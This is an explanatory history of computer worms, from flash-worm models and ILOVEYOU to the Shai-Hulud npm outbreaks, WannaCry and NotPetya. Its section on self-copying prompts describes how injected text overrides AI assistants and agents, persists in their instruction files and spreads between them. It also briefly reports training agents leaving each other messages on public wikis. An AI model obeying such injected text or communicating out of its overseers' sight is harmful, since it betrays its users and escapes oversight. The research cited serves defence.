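A worm that scans at random spends much of an outbreak finding its first few thousand victims, and towards the end it wastes effort because most of the vulnerable machines it finds are already infected. Staniford and colleagues calculated how fast a worm could spread if its author prepared in advance and made the copies divide the scanning among themselves. In one simulation, a worm with these advantages and a faster scanner infected nearly all of 300,000 vulnerable machines in about 15 minutes. They estimated that with more preparation a small worm could reach almost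 every vulnerable server on the internet in under 30 seconds.

Two years later Staniford and three co-authors judged this estimate far too cautious. In *The Top Speed of Flash Worms* (2004), a simulated worm based on Slammer infected 95% of a million vulnerable machines in 510 milliseconds. The 2002 and 2004 figures both come from calculation and simulation. The 2002 paper acknowledges that copies of a worm might slow one another's spread by congesting the network, as Slammer's did a few months later.

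Planning helps a worm reach the vulnerable machines sooner, but does not increase their number. Speed matters because it leaves defenders no time to respond. The 2002 paper also warned of a slow worm that would hide in ordinary traffic and might reach 10 million machines before anyone noticed.

### One flaw on millions of machines

The number of vulnerable machines, *N*, limits how many a worm can infect. A larger *N* also raises the worm's growth rate, *K*, because random probes hit vulnerable machines more often. If twice as many computers share a flaw, a randomly scanning worm can infect twice as many and grows twice as fast. Staniford and colleagues expected worm writers to focus on widely used software for both reasons.

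In September 2003, eight months after Slammer, seven security specialists argued in *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) that this made Microsoft's dominance a danger to society. They cited an estimate that Windows made up 94% of the operating systems sold to American consumers in 2002. The publisher, a computer industry trade group, had long opposed Microsoft's business practices, though it said the specialists had reached their conclusions independently.

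Geer and colleagues distinguish two kinds of attack that could threaten a whole society. The first hits a unique and essential system, such as air traffic control. There are few such systems, so a society can spend heavily to protect them. The second, which they call "cascade failure", spreads from machine to machine, most easily when the machines are alike.

The usual protection against breakdown is a spare, such as a backup generator. Spares work against random faults because two machines rarely fail at the same time, but they do not help if both machines have the same flaw and a worm can reach both. A spare of a different kind does help, because one flaw is less likely to affect both machines. Schneier (2010), in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture*, compares the problem to the Irish potato famine of the 1840s, when genetically identical potatoes all died of the same rot. Geer and colleagues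 proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in government or in any critical industry.

In 2001, a worm called Code Red II attacked the same web server flaw as the unrelated Code Red worm, but its exploit worked only on Windows 2000. On the older Windows NT, it crashed the machine without infecting it. A modest difference between two versions of one product was therefore enough to keep the worm from spreading to NT machines, although the crashes still did harm. The original Code Red also crashed some routers and printers that it could not infect, so using different equipment did not give full protection.

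However, the share of computers running Windows is a poor measure of the danger. Geer and colleagues wrote that Slammer and Nimda had attacked millions of Windows computers, but Slammer had about 75,000 known victims. Slammer and Code Red exploited server software that only some Windows machines ran. The danger depends on how many machines run the flawed component and accept connections from outside.

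A cap of one half would also have changed less than the farming comparison suggests. If half as many machines had been vulnerable, Slammer's doubling time would have risen from 8.5 to 17 seconds, and it would have infected half of those 37,500 machines in a little over four minutes. The cap would have halved the number of victims, but the worm would still have spread too fast for anyone to intervene.

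*Inside the Slammer Worm* adds that less common software is no longer safe. Attackers once had little reason to write scanning worms for populations of 20,000 vulnerable machines or fewer, because random probes seldom found them. A worm as fast as Slammer could infect 20,000 machines in under an hour. If the worm carries only one exploit, software diversity still limits it to those 20,000 machines.

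### The cost of diversity

Dave Aucsmith replied in *Monoculture* (2003), a published exchange with Geer, that "diversity has a cost". Organisations standardise their computers because it makes them cheaper to buy, run and maintain. Many also write their own applications and would need a version for each system. He pointed out that an airline does not fly as many types of aircraft as possible just because a design fault could ground one of them. He preferred to vary the defences, such as firewalls and antivirus software, and keep the systems behind them standard.

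Freedom to Tinker (2004), a technology policy blog, described software uniformity as an economic trade-off. Buyers of a popular product face more attacks, a "monoculture penalty", but gain compatibility with everyone else. Uniformity might therefore be efficient, though the blog did not assume that the market would strike the right balance. Each buyer who chooses the popular system also makes it a slightly better target, and part of the added risk falls on its other users.

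Another objection is that each added system brings its own flaws. Michael Gartenberg, an analyst quoted in InternetNews' *Diversity Not the Answer to Monoculture Computing*, raised both this objection and the one about cost. eWeek's *There's More than One Monoculture* argued that the Morris worm had exploited several flaws, and that its victims' common weakness was carelessness. Administrators who look after several systems would probably make more mistakes.

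Using more than one operating system can make a company less likely to lose all its computers to worms, without reducing its expected loss. Suppose that each year every operating system has an independent 10% chance of being hit by a worm that disables all the machines running it. A company with one system has a 10% chance of losing all its computers. If it divides them equally between two systems, its chance of losing at least half rises to 19%, but its chance of losing all of them falls to 1%. The expected loss is 10% of its machines either way.

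Diversity is therefore worth paying for if losing everything is much more than twice as bad as losing half. That may be true of a hospital that can treat emergencies with half its computers, but not of an office where each half is useless without the other. The benefit also shrinks if one worm can attack both systems, as the Morris worm did with its separate versions for VAX and Sun computers.

Schneier, who had co-written *CyberInsecurity*, still considered uniform software dangerous in 2010, but by then he thought it more important to make the existing infrastructure survive. Microsoft had already adopted an easier form of diversity. In March 2006 it announced that Windows Vista would scramble parts of its code, making copies differ in ways that users would not notice but that could defeat an exploit, according to eWeek's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006). Geer, who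 had lost his job at a consulting company after the 2003 report, felt "total vindication". Shared flaws remained, and in 2017 the leaked exploit EternalBlue still worked on enough Windows machines to carry WannaCry and NotPetya around the world.

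## Spread through trust: email, software packages and AI assistants

EternalBlue exploited a flaw in Windows. A worm can also spread without one if a person or program accepts it from a trusted source, such as a colleague's email or an update to familiar software. Patches do little against this because the computer is doing what its user asked. Email worms used this method around the turn of the century, and worms in software packages have used it since 2025. In experiments, text has also spread from one AI assistant to another.

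### ILOVEYOU, step by step

On 4 May 2000, computer users around the world received an email with the subject line "ILOVEYOU" and a request to open the attached love letter. CERT/CC (2000), the emergency centre founded after the Morris worm, noted that most recipients would recognise the sender. The attachment was a script, a short program that ran when someone opened it. Its name ended in ".TXT.vbs", but Windows hid the ".vbs", so it looked like a text file.

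Bishop (2000), in *Analysis of the ILOVEYOU Worm*, traced what the script did:

1. It saved three copies of itself and set two of them to run whenever the computer restarted.
2. It changed the web browser's home page so that the browser would offer the user a second program, which stole passwords.
3. It went through every address book in Outlook, Microsoft's mail program, and sent each person a copy. It also recorded whom it had mailed, so that later runs reached only new contacts.
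4. It searched the computer's disks and any shared network drives, and replaced pictures and scripts with copies of itself. It hid music files and left a copy of the worm under a similar name.
5. It set up a popular chat program, if the computer had one, to send the worm to people in the same chat channels.

The fourth step did most of the lasting damage and helped the worm spread. Anyone who opened a replaced picture on a shared drive started the worm again. CERT/CC warned that owners might never recover these files, because the worm had overwritten them rather than deleted them.

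The password theft was less successful. The trade magazine Redmond Channel Partner (2000) reported on the first day that the websites offering the second program were already down. It described the immediate danger to companies as the volume of email, which could clog their mail servers.

Bishop judged that ILOVEYOU "did not apply any new techniques" and could have done far more damage. The script did nothing on Unix computers and little on Macintoshes, but he showed that someone could write a similar worm for either.

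### A disputed count and a dropped case

Estimates of how many computers ILOVEYOU infected differ by a factor of about 100. By the afternoon of 8 May, more than 650 sites had reported a total of over 500,000 affected systems to CERT/CC. Purdue cyberTAP (2024), a university security programme, estimates that the worm affected around 45 million users in ten days, and Halstead and Righetti give a figure of about 50 million systems.

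CERT/CC's figure is a minimum, since it covers only four days and the sites that reported. The larger figures are harder to assess because an "affected" user might be someone who opened the attachment, someone who received it and deleted it, or someone whose mail stopped working for a day. Researchers counted the victims of Code Red and Slammer by watching for random probes, but they couldn't count ILOVEYOU's victims this way because it sent none. The evidence supports a figure of at least half a million, and estimates in the tens of millions may be far too high.

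The worm came from the Philippines. According to EasyTechJunkie, a consumer technology site, police there arrested the suspected authors but released them because the country had no computer security law to charge them under. The United States already had such a law when Robert Morris released his worm. Onel de Guzman, a 24-year-old student when the worm appeared, said in 2020 that he had released it to steal passwords and get free internet access, and that he had not expected it to cause damage worldwide.

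### Contacts and clicks

An email worm's speed depends on how often people read their mail, and its reach depends on whom they know. In March 1999, Melissa mailed itself to the first 50 contacts in each victim's address book, in a message that promised risqué content. ILOVEYOU mailed itself to every contact in the address book.

In 2004, MyDoom infected about 500,000 computers and turned them into a network that could overload chosen websites. It took an estimated eight months of labour, compared with two weeks for ILOVEYOU, yet it infected no more computers than CERT/CC's minimum figure for ILOVEYOU.

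The reproduction number *R* has a simple form for a worm that mails each contact once:

**R = contacts mailed × share of messages that arrive × share of recipients who run the attachment**

The last factor includes only people whose computers can run the worm. With illustrative values, the formula gives:

| Situation | Calculation | *R* |
|---|---|---|
| 50 contacts, no filter, 10% run it | 50 × 1 × 0.10 | 5 |
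| 50 contacts, no filter, 2% run it | 50 × 1 × 0.02 | 1 |
| 50 contacts, filter stops 90%, 10% run it | 50 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 0.5 |
| 200 contacts, filter stops 90%, 10% run it | 200 × 0.10 × 0.10 | 2 |

At *R* = 5, one infected computer leads to 5 more, then 25, and more than 15,000 in the sixth round. That growth requires only one recipient in ten to make a mistake. A worm that mails 200 people can keep spreading even if 99 in 100 of them never see or open the message.

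These figures assume that every contact is still uninfected. But colleagues appear in one another's address books, so a worm soon runs out of new victims within an office and needs contacts elsewhere to keep spreading.

A worm also spreads more easily when some users have far more contacts than others. Suppose that half of all users have 10 contacts and half have 90, for an average of 50, and that everyone in a person's address book has that person in theirs. People with 90 contacts appear in nine times as many address books, so they receive nine in ten of the worm's messages. The average recipient therefore has 82 contacts, or 81 apart from the sender. If 1.5% of recipients run the attachment, *R* is about 1.2 and the worm spreads. Using the average of 50 contacts would give *R* = 0.75 and wrongly predict that the worm dies out.

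An administrator who knew only the average user's habits would have underestimated this worm. Protecting the best-connected users first would slow it more than protecting the same number of users chosen at random.

### Why email worms faded

Most antivirus companies could detect the ILOVEYOU worm within 24 hours, but many early filters checked only for its subject line. Bishop describes how imitators got past these filters by changing the subject to a joke, or to a notice that the recipient had paid about $300 for a Mother's Day present. Recipients opened the "invoice" to find out how to dispute the charge.

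CERT/CC said that filters could search the body of each message instead, but this might take more computing time than busy mail servers could spare. Sites could also block every attachment of a type that Windows would run, whatever the message said. The centre also suggested switching off the Windows feature that ran scripts, though this could disable functions that people wanted.

Bishop proposed running attachments in a *sandbox*, an environment that blocks a program's access to most files and other programs. A worm in a sandbox could not read the address book or overwrite pictures. He acknowledged that some legitimate programs would stop working too.

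Filtering improved quickly. Halstead and Righetti report that Microsoft introduced a new filter in 2003 that stopped more than 90% of unwanted mail by 2004, and that Google now claims to stop over 99.9%. In the example with 50 contacts, a 90% filter lowers *R* from 5 to 0.5, and a 99.9% filter lowers it to 0.005. These rates are for junk mail in general, and a filter may do worse against a message from a known sender. But even a much less effective filter could lower *R* below the threshold of 1 for many email worms.

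Halstead and Righetti also credit Microsoft's regular patches, which began in 2003, and the new update setting of 2004. These probably did more against worms that exploited flaws, such as Sasser, than against those that users opened themselves. A patch can't stop a user from opening a program, although an update can change what the mail program will run.

Filters and automatic updates worked without each user having to become more careful, but they did not stop every attacker. The Storm Worm still spread by email and deception in 2007, though its creators were more sophisticated than the lone hackers behind many earlier worms.

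### Shai-Hulud and stolen publishing credentials

Programmers build much of their software from *packages*, ready-made pieces of code that other people maintain. JavaScript programmers get most of their packages from npm, a public registry. A package often depends on others, which npm installs automatically, and a package may run a script during installation. To publish a new version, a maintainer uses a token, a kind of password often stored on the maintainer's computer. Anyone who steals the token can publish under the maintainer's name.

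The Shai-Hulud worm has exploited this arrangement since September 2025. *Self-Propagating Supply-Chain Worms Are Now Routine* (Trent, 2026) describes how it spreads. When a programmer installs an infected package, the worm searches the computer for publishing credentials and uses them to publish infected versions of every package they give access to. When other maintainers install one of these, the worm repeats the process, so the attacker has to break in only once.

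Hackread's *19,000 Repos Hit* (2025) reported about 180 packages for the first outbreak, and CyberScoop reported almost 500 for the second, in November. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked the outbreaks of spring 2026. Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026) reported over 400 packages for a variant called ChainDrop. The security company Aikido counted at least 868, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*.

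| Outbreak | npm packages infected | Details |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | about 180 | Began with stolen credentials |
| November 2025 | almost 500 | Exposed over 26,000 collections of code in under 24 hours |
| 29 April 2026 | 4 | Targeted programmers who use SAP's business software |
| 11 May 2026 | 169 | Began at TanStack, a popular set of web development tools |
| 19 May 2026 | 323 | Began with one maintainer's account and took about an hour |
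| 1 June 2026 | at least 32 | Began with a Red Hat employee's account |
| August 2026 (ChainDrop) | over 400, or at least 868 | Counts differ between reports |

These outbreaks resemble the email example with unequal address books. Most people who install a package publish none of their own, so the worm can steal their secrets but cannot spread further through npm from their computers. A few maintainers publish hundreds of packages. The outbreak of 19 May grew quickly because one account gave the worm access to many widely used charting tools.

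Some reports give much larger numbers, which measure how popular the packages were. The packages that ChainDrop infected had over two billion installations a month, and one of the TanStack packages alone had 12.7 million downloads a week. The number of computers that installed an infected version must be far smaller. The worm's main harm is also hard to count, because its operators or anyone else who finds the stolen credentials can use them later. These include credentials for cloud services, databases and, since May 2026, password managers.

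### How the worm got past the defences

npm responded to the first outbreaks by tightening its credentials. Hackread reported that it had set 9 December 2025 as the deadline to revoke an older type of token. This made stolen passwords less useful, but the attack of 11 May 2026 did not start with one.

According to Unit 42, the attackers combined three weaknesses in the automated system that TanStack used to build and publish its packages. They took a short-lived credential from the running system and published 84 infected releases within six minutes. The outbreak began with these technical flaws but then, like the others, spread through stolen credentials. Akamai, another security company, traced it from TanStack to packages linked to the AI company Mistral, the automation company UiPath and the search software OpenSearch.

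The infected TanStack packages carried valid certificates of origin. These certificates record which system built a package, and TanStack's own system had built the infected ones. They could not show that someone had tampered with that system beforehand. Unit 42 concluded that checking certificates is still necessary but no longer enough, and recommended watching what a package does during installation.

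The worm also made it risky to revoke a stolen token at once, which is the usual advice. For 24 hours, the May version checked every minute whether the token still worked and, if it did not, deleted the user's personal files. During that time, victims had to remove the worm before they revoked anything. *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* (Cross, 2026) reports the same check in an infected package in October.

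On 12 May someone published the worm's source code, and copies were soon available to other attackers. The worm that infected Red Hat's packages in June was derived from that code. Known versions could also still get into npm. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reported that in September Aikido found an already documented version in four new npm releases after a gap of 111 days. Later attackers could thus use other people's code in place of most of the skill they needed, as WannaCry's creators had used EternalBlue.

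AI tools were among the targets. The 29 April version of Shai-Hulud collected the settings of Anthropic's assistant Claude, which can contain credentials, and added its own files to the Claude settings folder in victims' projects. It signed these changes with Claude's name. But the worm spread by running ordinary code and did not need an AI model to do so.

### Prompts that copy themselves

An AI assistant receives its instructions as text, and also reads emails, web pages and files as text. If someone hides instructions in an email, the assistant may follow them as though they came from its user, which is called *prompt injection*. If the instructions include copying the hidden text into outgoing messages, assistants that read those messages may copy it too, so the text can spread like a worm.

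Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated this in 2024 with Morris II, named after the 1988 worm. They targeted an email assistant that stored incoming messages and looked up relevant ones when writing a reply. As *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) explains, the text had three parts: an attempt to override the assistant's normal instructions, a request to repeat the text, and a payload, which could, for example, make the assistant add private information to its replies.

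An updated version of the study used 2,000 emails from 20 employees of the energy company Enron. In one configuration, about one in five messages from an infected assistant compromised a new assistant. The researchers also passed the self-copying text through a chain of 20 assistants. The rate at which it both copied itself and carried out the payload stayed near 100% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and fell to 64% with Gemini 1.5 Pro.

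The researchers also hid a self-copying prompt in an image. They worked in a controlled environment and did not test any publicly available email assistant, according to Elgan's *Researchers develop malicious AI ‘worm’ targeting generative AI systems*.

### AgentWorm

Such text can do more in agents that run for months and control a computer. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw, an open-source agent with more than 40,000 active installations. OpenClaw agents can run commands and talk to people and other agents in group chats. Each agent can also edit the file of standing instructions that it reads whenever it starts.

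The worm is text that gets an agent to add it to this file. The agent then reads the text again at every restart, carries out the payload and passes the text on to other agents in its chats. The researchers counted a trial as a success only if the agent saved the text, ran the payload after a restart and passed the text on.

They ran 2,250 trials with five AI models and succeeded in 63%. The rate ranged from 40% for Kimi-K2.5 to 84% for Minimax-M2.5. An infected agent could make up to three attempts on each target, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's success rate from 54% on the first attempt to 78% by the third.

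The text could travel by three routes. The researchers measured success for all five models, and then tested how far an infection would travel along a chain of up to five agents:

| Route | Success rate | Average length of chain |
|---|---|---|
| Agents share a link to a web page | 51% | 4.1 |
| Agents recommend an infected add-on | 82% | 4.8 |
| Agents write out the text in a message | 55% | 3.0 |

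A web page or an add-on stays the same however many agents pass it on, but agents gradually change text that they write out themselves. In one case a "Coordinator directive" became a "Peer suggestion", which the next agent was less likely to obey. An ordinary program doesn't change in this way, because computers copy it exactly.

Some agents refused to run the payload but still passed the text on, so blocking the harmful command did not stop the worm. In all 90 tests of whether infected agents would correct themselves, the text was still in the instruction file after five restarts.

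To estimate how the worm might spread through a large population, Zhang and colleagues multiplied its success rate by the number of agents that an infected one contacts in each round. They assumed five contacts, so each infected agent would cause 5 × 0.84 = 4.2 new infections per round with the most easily infected AI model and 5 × 0.40 = 2 with the most resistant. In their modelled population of 40,000 agents, a rate of 4.2 brings the worm close to its peak in seven or eight rounds. Even if people clean half of the infected agents every round, infections level off at 37% to 58% of the population, depending on the AI model.

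The success rates come from experiments, but the five contacts are an assumption, and the model treats every agent as equally connected. If an agent only talks to the same five others, it can infect at most five, however long it stays infected. But an agent that keeps joining new chats could infect many more than 4.2 others, because the infection lasts for many rounds. The projection shows that an outbreak could sustain itself under plausible conditions, but it gives little indication of how large a real one would be.

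The tests had other limits. All the agents ran on one computer, in a private network, and the researchers infected the first agent themselves. They did not test any model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

OpenClaw's own sandbox stopped the worm completely, but none of the public configurations that the researchers examined had the necessary controls switched on. As with updates for Windows XP, a defence that users must switch on themselves may protect very few of them.

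### Later experiments and OpenAI's findings

In *Autonomous LLM Agent Worms*, Zha and Wang (2026) used AI models to search for wording that would keep its effect after agents summarised or paraphrased it while passing it on. The text spread along chains of three agents, across different agent programs, without anyone adapting it or taking any action after the first message. One useful place to hide it was the list of scheduled tasks that an agent reads automatically. Zha and Wang describe how often agents complied only as "high" or "lower", so their results are hard to compare with AgentWorm's.

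Their proposed defence labels any text that came from outside, keeps it from returning through the agent's own saved files, and limits what the agent may do after reading it. They prove that this prevents a worm from completing its cycle. The proof depends on the labels staying attached when an agent rewrites the text, which is hard to ensure when the agent constantly summarises what it reads.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) describes texts that researchers produced by a process like evolution, testing variants on chains of agents and keeping the ones that spread. In one experiment, the four payloads ranged from mildly annoying actions to some that could compromise the agent's computer. The successful texts often included the claim that agents needed to write things down to preserve them, an argument that seemed to work on the models.

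OpenAI's models have shown the same weakness. *GPT‑Red* (2026), from OpenAI, introduced an AI model trained to attack other models so that developers can fix those models' weaknesses. The Chinese trade publication CBINEWS covered OpenAI's later findings in *AI版蠕虫攻击现身* (2026), reporting that this attacker discovered self-copying prompts in June 2026 while OpenAI was training GPT-5.6.

In the simplest example, a user asked an assistant to answer an email from a personal trainer's office and book a session. The email contained a hidden request to reply in Spanish and quote the whole message at the end. The assistant did both, so its reply carried the same request to the next reader. In another test, a false system warning in a dataset led a model to delete a report and copy the attack into a file. Both attacks worked on a small model, GPT-5.4-mini. A more complicated attack, which led the model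 through several messages on the workplace chat service Slack, worked on the larger GPT-5.5.

These examples show that such attacks are possible, but they don't provide a rate that could be used to estimate spread. OpenAI responded by including self-copying prompts in the training of future models. The Hacker News (2026) reported that earlier training of this kind had left GPT-5.6 Sol with a sixth as many failures as GPT-5.5 on one prompt-injection test. *OpenAI's GPT-Red Finds Self-Replicating Prompt Injections* (Cross, 2026) adds that outside commentators also want companies to restrict which agents can write files and send messages.

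No outbreak of self-copying prompts outside a laboratory is publicly known. OpenAI found no sign of one beyond its training environments. The nearest case is a different kind of event. Between May and July 2026, agents in training left one another thousands of messages on public websites to help with their tasks (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*).

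### Each victim supplies its own model

A self-copying prompt transfers only text, which may be no longer than an email. The victim's assistant provides the model, the computing power and the access to files and accounts, so the prompt, unlike a self-copying agent, does not have to move weights or find a computer that can run them. However, it can spread only where people already use suitable assistants.

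The text also has no abilities of its own to measure, so the harm it could do depends on what each victim's assistant can do and what its owner has allowed it to do. The same words might make one assistant send a few odd replies and make another, which has permission to run commands, hand over every password on a computer. A more capable assistant may be better at recognising the trick, but it can also do more harm if it is fooled.

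This dependence can help defenders, because a company that runs the model behind many assistants on its own servers can replace it for all of them at once. Owners who run open-weight models on their own computers have to install a safer version themselves, and past delays in patching suggest that many would be slow to do so.

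## WannaCry and NotPetya: from spread to damage

Slammer's harm eased as the network congestion cleared. WannaCry and NotPetya encrypted files on the machines they reached, so their victims went on losing money for weeks after the worms had stopped spreading. Auditors, economists and courts have studied these losses in detail. Much of the damage depended on how the victims had set up their networks and how long they could operate without them.

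### One exploit behind both worms

EternalBlue exploits a flaw in the part of Windows that lets computers share files over a network. An attacker who can reach this service on an unpatched machine can take full control of the machine without the user doing anything. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers leaked EternalBlue, the National Security Agency's exploit for the flaw, on 14 April. WannaCry appeared on 12 May and NotPetya on 27 June.

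When WannaCry struck, the patch had been available for more than eight weeks, compared with about three weeks for Code Red and six months for Slammer. But Microsoft no longer supported Windows XP and released a patch for it only after the attack.

### WannaCry and its failed ransom

Each copy of WannaCry scanned its local network and random internet addresses for computers that offered file sharing. It used EternalBlue to break into the unpatched ones, copied itself onto them and encrypted their files. A message then demanded $300 in bitcoin, rising to $600 after three days. *Investigation* (2017), by Britain's National Audit Office, reports that the worm affected more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries. The American and British governments later blamed North Korea.

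WannaCry failed as a way of making money. A month after the attack, its operators had received a little over 300 payments, or about one for every 700 infected machines, worth about $130,000 in total. All victims paid into the same three bitcoin accounts, so the operators had no easy way to tell who had paid and whose files to unlock. If the worm cost its victims about $1 billion, as Halstead and Righetti estimate, it did more than $7,000 of damage for every dollar it earned. The operators' inability to run a ransom business did not protect anyone, because the worm had already encrypted the files when the victims found out.

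### The web address that stopped it

Before encrypting anything, a new copy of WannaCry tried to contact a long, meaningless web address. If it got an answer, it shut down. At first nobody had registered the address, so every copy kept running.

Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the worm's code and registered it on the afternoon of 12 May, about seven hours after the outbreak began. He hoped to count infections and did not know that registering the address would stop the worm. From then on, new copies got a response from the address and quit.

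Hutchins thought the check that ended the outbreak was probably a clumsy attempt to protect the worm from study. Researchers often run suspicious programs on isolated computers that answer every request, even one sent to an address that does not exist. An answer would have indicated that the worm was running on such a computer.

The kill switch could not restore files the worm had already encrypted, and it worked only on machines that could reach the address. But its timing made a large difference. Of the 34 English hospital organisations the worm infected and locked out of their computers, 29 were in the north, the Midlands and the east. NHS England, which runs the health service, believes this was because the worm reached these regions earlier in the day, before Hutchins acted, and not because their security was worse.

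### How the worm disrupted English hospitals

According to the National Audit Office, WannaCry disrupted at least 80 of the 236 National Health Service (NHS) trusts in England, as well as 595 family doctors' practices. Trusts run hospitals, ambulances and other services.

The worm had not infected 46 of the 80 trusts. Some of these had shut down email and other systems as a precaution because they had received no central advice in time. Others shared records or systems with an infected trust. As in 1988, attempts to avoid infection caused some of the disruption and made it harder to coordinate a response. Many trusts could no longer receive official emails, so staff shared information through WhatsApp on their own phones.

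At infected trusts, staff could not open patient records or send test results. The worm also infected 1,220 pieces of diagnostic equipment, such as scanners. This was only 1% of the total, but hospitals disconnected other equipment to protect it. Five hospitals had to send some emergency patients elsewhere. NHS England ended its emergency response after a week.

All the infected organisations had computers without the patch. Most of these ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, and about 5% of NHS devices still ran Windows XP. Some XP machines were scanners that only the manufacturer could update. On 17 March and again on 28 April, NHS Digital, the service's technology agency, had told trusts to install the patch. However, the health department had no formal way to check whether they had done so. NHS Digital had inspected security at 88 trusts before the attack, and none had passed.

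Even without the patch, trusts could also have protected themselves by managing their firewalls properly. The auditors found no clear relationship between infection and how well a trust was led, but 23 of the 34 infected trusts employed more staff than the median trust. Some large trusts had formed through mergers and were running many versions of Windows.

A hospital in north-west England shows how early patching could limit a worm's spread. According to *Protecting our digital medicine infrastructure* (Adams, Connor and Whittaker, 2019), staff had patched more than 1,500 desktop computers in the weeks before the attack. The helpdesk received four calls about a strange message at about 11:30 am, and staff shut down every system within 45 minutes. The worm infected only 0.6% of the hospital's hardware, but the hospital still had to declare a major incident because it had switched off its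 own computers.

### Counting the harm to patients

NHS England counted 6,912 cancelled appointments. It estimated a total of about 19,500 by adding the follow-up appointments that would normally have gone with them. At least 139 patients with an urgent referral for possible cancer had an appointment cancelled. No NHS organisation reported harm to a patient, and none paid the ransom.

These counts do not show how far the week differed from a normal one, because hospitals cancel well over 100,000 outpatient appointments every week. *A retrospective impact analysis of the WannaCry cyberattack on the NHS* (Ghafur, Kristensen and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by comparing infected with uninfected trusts, using hospital records from April to June 2017. Its statistical model accounted for weekdays, public holidays and lasting differences between hospitals.

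During the week of the attack, infected trusts admitted about 6% fewer patients a day than expected. Planned admissions fell by 9% and emergency admissions by 4%. Infected trusts also cancelled about 13,500 more outpatient appointments than expected. Activity across all trusts was close to normal, which suggests other hospitals took in many of the diverted patients.

Ghafur and colleagues found no increase in deaths in emergency departments. Their data rule out a large immediate increase but are consistent with up to about 0.1 extra deaths per trust per day, or roughly 20 in a week across the infected trusts. The records also do not cover patients who died later because of a delayed diagnosis.

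Estimates of the cost differ because they count different things:

| Estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Ghafur and colleagues | £5.9 million | Lost hospital activity at infected trusts |
| Health department, during the attack | £19.5 million | Lost output across the NHS, including family doctors, and some technical support |
| Health department, afterwards | £73 million | Recovering data and restoring systems |

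To estimate lost care, the department assumed that the attack had disrupted 1% of all NHS services, whereas Ghafur and colleagues used recorded changes in activity. By either estimate, restoring the computers cost several times as much as the treatment that hospitals failed to provide. The worm lasted less than a day, and most of its cost to the NHS therefore came after it had stopped.

### How NotPetya entered companies

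NotPetya's creators started with M.E.Doc, an accounting program that companies in Ukraine used to send tax information to the government, so they did not need to scan the internet for victims.

*Merck & Co., Inc. v. Ace American Insurance Company* (2023), a ruling by the New Jersey Superior Court Appellate Division in an insurance dispute, quotes an investigation by the drug company Merck. The investigation found that the attackers had gained access to the software maker's code and update system before 14 April 2017. They added a backdoor, a hidden way in, to the official updates. A Merck server in Ukraine automatically checked for updates and installed the infected ones. The attackers could then collect information from Merck's systems and send them instructions, disguised as routine update checks, until they released the worm on 27 June.

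This first step relied on trust, as did the infected software packages of 2025 and 2026. Customers who installed every M.E.Doc update promptly also installed the backdoor.

### Stolen passwords and fully patched machines

Once inside a company, NotPetya could use EternalBlue to spread to unpatched machines. It also carried a version of Mimikatz, a tool that a French researcher created in 2011 (Columbia SIPA, 2022). Mimikatz can extract the login details that Windows keeps in memory for a machine's users. NotPetya used these details to log in to other computers and run itself there.

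The patch for EternalBlue could not prevent this, because the other computers accepted a valid login. NotPetya could spread from a single unpatched machine, or one with M.E.Doc, to thousands of patched machines if an administrator had logged in to the original machine.

The Danish shipping company Maersk had installed the patch, according to its technology chief, Adam Banks, in Computer Weekly's *NotPetya offers industry-wide lessons, says Maersk’s tech chief*. But the day before the attack, an administrator with access to the whole network had logged in to the server that ran M.E.Doc to prepare to move it to a cloud service. NotPetya stole this administrator's login first. Banks said the worm then infected 55,000 users' computers and 7,000 servers within seven minutes.

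He guesses that it would have infected only 400 to 500 machines if no employee had held permanent administrator rights. At a previous employer, administrators had to request these rights for each task, and the rights soon expired. If he is right, the company's policy of allowing permanent rights multiplied the number of infected machines by more than 100.

NotPetya seems to have spread at a similar speed at Merck, where it infected about 10,000 machines within 90 seconds, 20,000 within five minutes and eventually more than 40,000. If it began on one machine, infections doubled about every seven seconds during the first 90 seconds, close to Slammer's rate across the whole internet.

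But the spread then slowed, and NotPetya took three and a half minutes to grow from 10,000 infections to 20,000. If every machine had been able to infect every other, as the logistic curve assumes, this would have taken about ten seconds. Some parts of Merck's network were probably harder to reach than others, or the stolen logins did not work everywhere. Even so, three and a half minutes was too short for staff to respond.

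### Why victims could not buy back their files

NotPetya imitated ransomware, programs that encrypt files and demand money for the key. It was named for its resemblance to Petya, an earlier ransomware program. Like Petya, it encrypted the table that Windows uses to find files on a disk, which left the computer unable to start, and then displayed a demand for payment.

Real ransomware needs a record that matches each victim with a key, because victims will not pay if nobody gets files back. *Pirates without Borders* (Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva, 2020) reports that NotPetya was not designed to keep track of the codes for unlocking files. Victims sent thousands of dollars within hours, but paying was useless. NotPetya in effect destroyed data, and the ransom demand disguised this.

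Banks later recalled that Microsoft had found a way to unlock Maersk's encrypted computers, as reported in Infosecurity Magazine's *#Infosec2025*. However, its engineers would have had to unlock each machine separately. That might have helped a small office, but with tens of thousands of machines it was faster to wipe the disks and start again.

### How Maersk rebuilt its network

Maersk carried about one in five of the world's shipping containers. When its computers failed, it could not take new orders. Fortune's *Ransomware Attacks Halts Shipping Giant Maersk in Its Tracks* (2017) reported congestion at some of Maersk's 76 port terminals, including ones in the United States, India, Spain and the Netherlands.

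Banks ordered a shutdown of the whole network, which took six to eight hours. At the Copenhagen head office, only eight of 3,492 computers still worked. Banks says NotPetya destroyed 49,000 laptops, about 3,500 servers and about 1,000 of Maersk's 1,200 applications. The company's security chief, Andy Powell, gave slightly lower figures in Riviera's *Maersk's chief information security officer shares how the company changed*: more than 40,000 users' machines and 3,000 servers.

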